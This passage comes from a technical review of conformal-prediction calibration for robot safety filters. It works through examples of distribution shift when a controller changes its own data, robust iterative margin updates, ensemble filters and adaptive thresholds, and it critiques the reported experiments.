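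With no violations in 35 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk of a violation per episode is still about 8%. With two violations, as on Cube, the bound is about 17%. The percentages for the versions without tubes fit 36 trials rather than the stated 35, but this hardly changes these bounds.

The safety rates don't test Theorem 1, because a run can leave its tube without violating a constraint. On Rope, SLS² had no violations even though its error bound allowed 40% miscoverage. A direct test would measure the fraction of runs that leave their tubes. Nath and colleagues plot example runs with their tubes, including a rope run that stays inside, but they don't report how often runs leave them.

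All of these safety tests took place in simulation. On hardware, two robot arms stretched a real rope and moved it forward to match goal images, but there was no obstacle, and the planner used neither tubes nor a constraint classifier. Fang and Chou ran their constrained solver on a real four-legged robot, which walked through an obstacle field at 50 control steps per second without a collision. That robot planned with a model of its body and legs, not with latent states learned from images.

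## Recalibrating when the controller changes its own data

SLS² takes its calibration data from runs of other controllers, so its margins may not fit the states its own planner visits. Recording new data with the planner itself and calibrating again may not fix this, because a new threshold changes the plans, and the changed plans may lead to states that the new data don't represent either.

Suppose a warehouse robot predicts where people will walk and keeps a margin around each predicted path. With a cautious margin of 1 m, it takes a narrow aisle in 10% of runs and a wide aisle in the rest. In the narrow aisle people step aside for the robot, so the prediction is off by more than 0.5 m in 32% of runs, compared with 2% in the wide aisle. Over all runs, the share is

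0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%.

A margin of 0.5 m therefore seems to meet a 5% limit. But with this margin more plans through the narrow aisle pass the safety check, and the robot now goes that way in 60% of runs. The error rate becomes

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 32% = 20%.

Recalibrating on the new runs would widen the margin and send the robot back to the wide aisle, where 0.5 m would again look sufficient.

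### A safe controller that calibration makes unsafe

The change can be much worse than from 5% to 20%. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct a system with one state x, which must not fall below 0. Runs start between 0 and 1 and last 2 s. The model predicts that an action u changes x at the rate u, but the real rate is −(1 + x)u, so the system moves in the opposite direction to the prediction.

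The calibration data come from a controller that always applies u = −0.3. With this input, x rises in the real system and every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the model error stays below 1.34 throughout, so a designer who permits a 10% risk sets the margin to 1.34.

A safety filter with this margin is meant to push x upwards fast enough to outweigh a model error of that size. It applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x, but this drives the real system down. The model error is at least 2.5 from the start, so the share of runs within the margin drops from 90% to zero, and every run leaves the safe region in less than a second. A model that gets the direction of motion wrong is an extreme case, but the calibration was correct for the controller that produced the data.

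### A budget for the change of controller

The earlier paper *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a remedy for robots among people who react to them. In each round, which the paper calls an episode, the robot carries out many runs with the same controller, and the method uses these runs to set the margin for the next controller.

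In their main example, a car has to stay clear of a pedestrian. The car plans all T steps of a run in advance, using a fixed prediction of the pedestrian's path. The calibration score of a run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any step. A margin that covers this score therefore covers the entire run, unlike the per-step margins of SLS².

The method needs a constant β that bounds how strongly the pedestrian reacts. If two plans differ by at most D in every action, the pedestrian's position can differ by at most β × D at any step. With β = 2, for example, changing the car's speed by up to 0.1 m/s can shift the pedestrian by up to 0.2 m.

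Let q be the threshold calibrated on the current round. The margin r′ for the next round must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + β × D,

where D is the difference between the new plan and the current one. The second term is a budget for the shift in the data. To see why it is enough, imagine that the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, meets the car once under each plan. The two paths differ by at most β × D, so the score can rise by no more than that. If q covers the score under the old plan, r′ covers it under the new one.

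The bound on the reaction holds for every pair of plans, so it also holds for the plan the optimiser selects. This avoids the selection effect, but it requires allowing for the strongest possible reaction.

The new plan itself depends on r′, so the inequality has the unknown margin on both sides. One solution is to try different margins, compute the plan for each, and take the smallest that satisfies the inequality. A faster one assumes that the plan changes by at most L for each unit of change in the margin. With κ = βL and the current margin r, the smallest margin that is certain to satisfy the inequality is

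r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q ≤ r,

r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q > r,

provided that κ is below 1. Suppose the current margin is 2 m, the new data give q = 0.8 m, and κ = 0.5. The next margin is then 1.2 m, which consists of the calibrated 0.8 m and a budget of 0.4 m. If q stays at 0.8 m, the margins after that are 0.93 m and 0.84 m. The budget shrinks as the controller settles, so most of the extra caution is temporary.

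In the warehouse, the plan jumps from one aisle to the other at a certain margin, so no finite L exists. Trying out margins would still work. Switching aisles changes the actions so much that the budget would probably exceed any margin that fits the narrow aisle, and the robot would stay in the wide one. It would be safe there but would never test whether the narrow aisle was safe too.

### The theorem and its constants

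Let a be the permitted risk per run and b the permitted chance that the calibration runs are misleading. The theorem states that, with confidence of at least 1 − b,

P(the whole run is safe under the next controller) ≥ 1 − a.

This bounds episode risk directly, under four conditions:

- The runs in a round are independent and come from the same conditions as later use.
- β really is an upper bound on the reaction.
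- The first controller is already safe enough, for example because its margin is very large.
- The planner finds a plan that satisfies the new margin.

To achieve the stated confidence, the method calibrates more strictly than ordinary split conformal prediction. From n runs, it takes the score with rank

n × (1 − a + √(ln(1/b) / 2n)), rounded up.

With 1,000 runs, a = 10% and b = 5%, this is the 939th smallest score. With fewer than 150 runs, the rank exceeds n and the method gives no threshold. A risk limit of 1% requires almost 15,000 runs in every round. The robot must also perform these runs under a controller that may violate the constraint at the permitted rate, so 1,000 runs at a 10% limit could include about 100 violations.

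Each round's guarantee depends on the data from the round before, so the chance of a misleading sample stays at 5% in each round. Over 20 rounds, however, these chances add up to 100%, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the probability that all 20 margins were valid.

A separate theorem concerns whether the margins settle at a target margin, one that covers exactly the permitted share of scores under the controller it produces. Apart from calibration error, each round multiplies the distance to this target by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. Even at κ = 0.3, a persistent calibration error can leave the margin off target by up to ten times that error.

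A valid κ is hard to obtain. The formula for β multiplies the sensitivities of successive steps, so β grows exponentially with the length of the run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β and L instead, by comparing plans and pedestrian paths at a range of margins. This lowers confidence in the guarantee by the probability that the estimates are too small. For a cable that can snag on an obstacle or slip off it, a tiny change in the action may completely change the outcome, so there may be no useful bound to estimate.

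### From reactions to model error

The 2026 paper applies the same update to model error. Instead of fixed action sequences, its controllers use a rule that responds to the measured state, and D becomes the largest difference between the old and new rules at any state. One type of controller uses a control barrier function, a measure of distance from danger that must not fall too quickly. Another uses a control Lyapunov function, which must keep falling so that the system settles at a target. For both types, the margin r is the model error the controller allows for, and the theorem again holds for the whole run.

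The first controller no longer has to be safe, because the guarantee only starts with the second round. In the paper's maze test, the robot's initial margin came from runs with no margin, and a controller without a margin collided in 74% of runs. That collision rate is acceptable in a simulator but not on most physical robots.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set κ to 0.3 in the maze test, but the formula gives several hundred or more. Runs last 12 s and the controller's sensitivity to position is at least 0.6 per second, which makes the exponential factor in β over 1,300. The guarantee applies only if 0.3 is large enough. The true sensitivity may be far below the formula's bound, because all runs head for the same goal and differences between them tend to shrink.

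### Tests of the updated margins

In the pedestrian simulation, each run had 50 steps of 0.1 s, and the car had to stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian. The pedestrian moved away from the car, but the prediction did not take the car into account. With 1,000 runs per round and a 10% limit, the robust margin shrank to about 0.78 m, and the pedestrian stayed within the margin at the required rate throughout.

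A controller that recalibrated without the budget had almost no runs within the margin in the early rounds, and recovered only when its margin settled. Two controllers with a fixed margin of about 0.54 m also had almost none. Their plans had lower objective values but no valid guarantee. Since the pedestrian steps away from the car, leaving the margin doesn't necessarily mean a collision.

In a second test, a quadcopter flew among five others. With κ = 0.6, its margin fell from 8 m to 3.8 m after one update and to about 1 m after five, and the reward for progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.7. No collisions occurred with any of the methods, even without the budget. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

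The test used the largest of five separately calibrated margins so that safety would hold for all five quadcopters at once. But if each quadcopter stays within the margin in at least 90% of runs, all five are guaranteed to do so together in only 50%. A joint guarantee of 90% would require each quadcopter to exceed the margin in no more than 2% of runs.

In the maze test, a robot steered past 17 circular obstacles, and the model error was largest near them. Each round had 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs. The table shows the results after 20 rounds.

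| Margin | Final value | Runs with model error within the margin | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated without a budget | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with a budget | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the last margin met the 90% target for model error, and it was just 6% wider than the margin calibrated once. But all three margins prevented every collision, so the budget helped meet the model error target without lowering the violation rate. In a third test, which balanced a pendulum, all three calibrated margins were almost equal and every run was stable, so a single calibration would have been enough.

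### Certifying the finished filter

A simpler option is to accept that the first calibration may be wrong and check the finished controller on new runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) does this for a filter that switches from an ordinary controller to a learned safe policy. Like the latent safety filter, this filter uses a learned value function V, which is positive where the safe policy should be able to avoid failure.

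V can overestimate safety, so the filter subtracts a calibrated margin from V and switches when the result is zero or less. To set the margin, Tabbara and colleagues run the filter without it, pick one state from each run, and compare V with what the safe policy achieves from that state. Adding the margin makes the filter switch earlier than it did when these data were collected. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore visit different states, which would break the exchangeability that their first guarantee assumes.

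They also test an ensemble of value functions, each with its own margin. The filter allows an action if at least one member classifies the next state as safe. If each of five members has a 5% chance of doing so wrongly, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 25%. The planner of Liu and colleagues uses the opposite, worst-case rule.

The second phase of the method addresses the shift by freezing the filter, drawing new starting states from the conditions of use, and recording how close each complete run comes to failure. Conformal prediction on these runs gives a guarantee for whole runs of the filter that will be deployed, and needs no sensitivity constant. But as in any test of a finished controller, adjusting the margin afterwards requires a new set of runs. The robust update, by contrast, gives a guarantee for the next controller before it has run.

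### Thresholds that adapt during a run

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold after every observation. In a simple version with a 5% target, the margin grows by 19 cm each time an error exceeds it and shrinks by 1 cm at every other step. After N steps with m misses, it has changed by

19m − (N − m) = 20m − N centimetres.

If prediction errors are bounded, the margin is too, because it shrinks when it is larger than every possible error and grows when it is smaller than all of them. Suppose the margin never changes by more than 2 meters overall. Then 20m differs from N by at most 200, so the share of misses, m/N, differs from 5% by at most 10/N, which is one percentage point after 1,000 steps.

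This argument makes no assumption about where the errors come from, so the long-run error rate will still approach 5% even if the controller changes its own data at every step. Reaching that rate requires neither β nor separate rounds of calibration.

However, the rule keeps shrinking the margin until a prediction error exceeds it. Suppose the margin starts at 1 m and the prediction is off by 30 cm at every step. The first miss is then certain to come after about 70 steps. If the planner has used the whole margin and the miss is a collision, the run ends, and no later steps can bring the average miss rate back to 5%.

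The average miss rate is also a poor measure of episode risk, which, like per-step risk, depends heavily on how the misses cluster. At an average of 5%, the risk of at least one miss in a 100-step episode can be anywhere from 5% to 100%. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive methods generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for the controller.

A lower target only delays the first miss. With a target of 0.1% and the same 20 cm scale of adjustment, the margin shrinks by 0.02 cm per step and reaches 30 cm after 3,500 steps, or 35 episodes of 100 steps. Adaptive thresholds therefore suit errors that the robot can recover from, such as briefly coming uncomfortably close to a person. Preventing an irreversible violation requires a margin that is large enough before the first error occurs.
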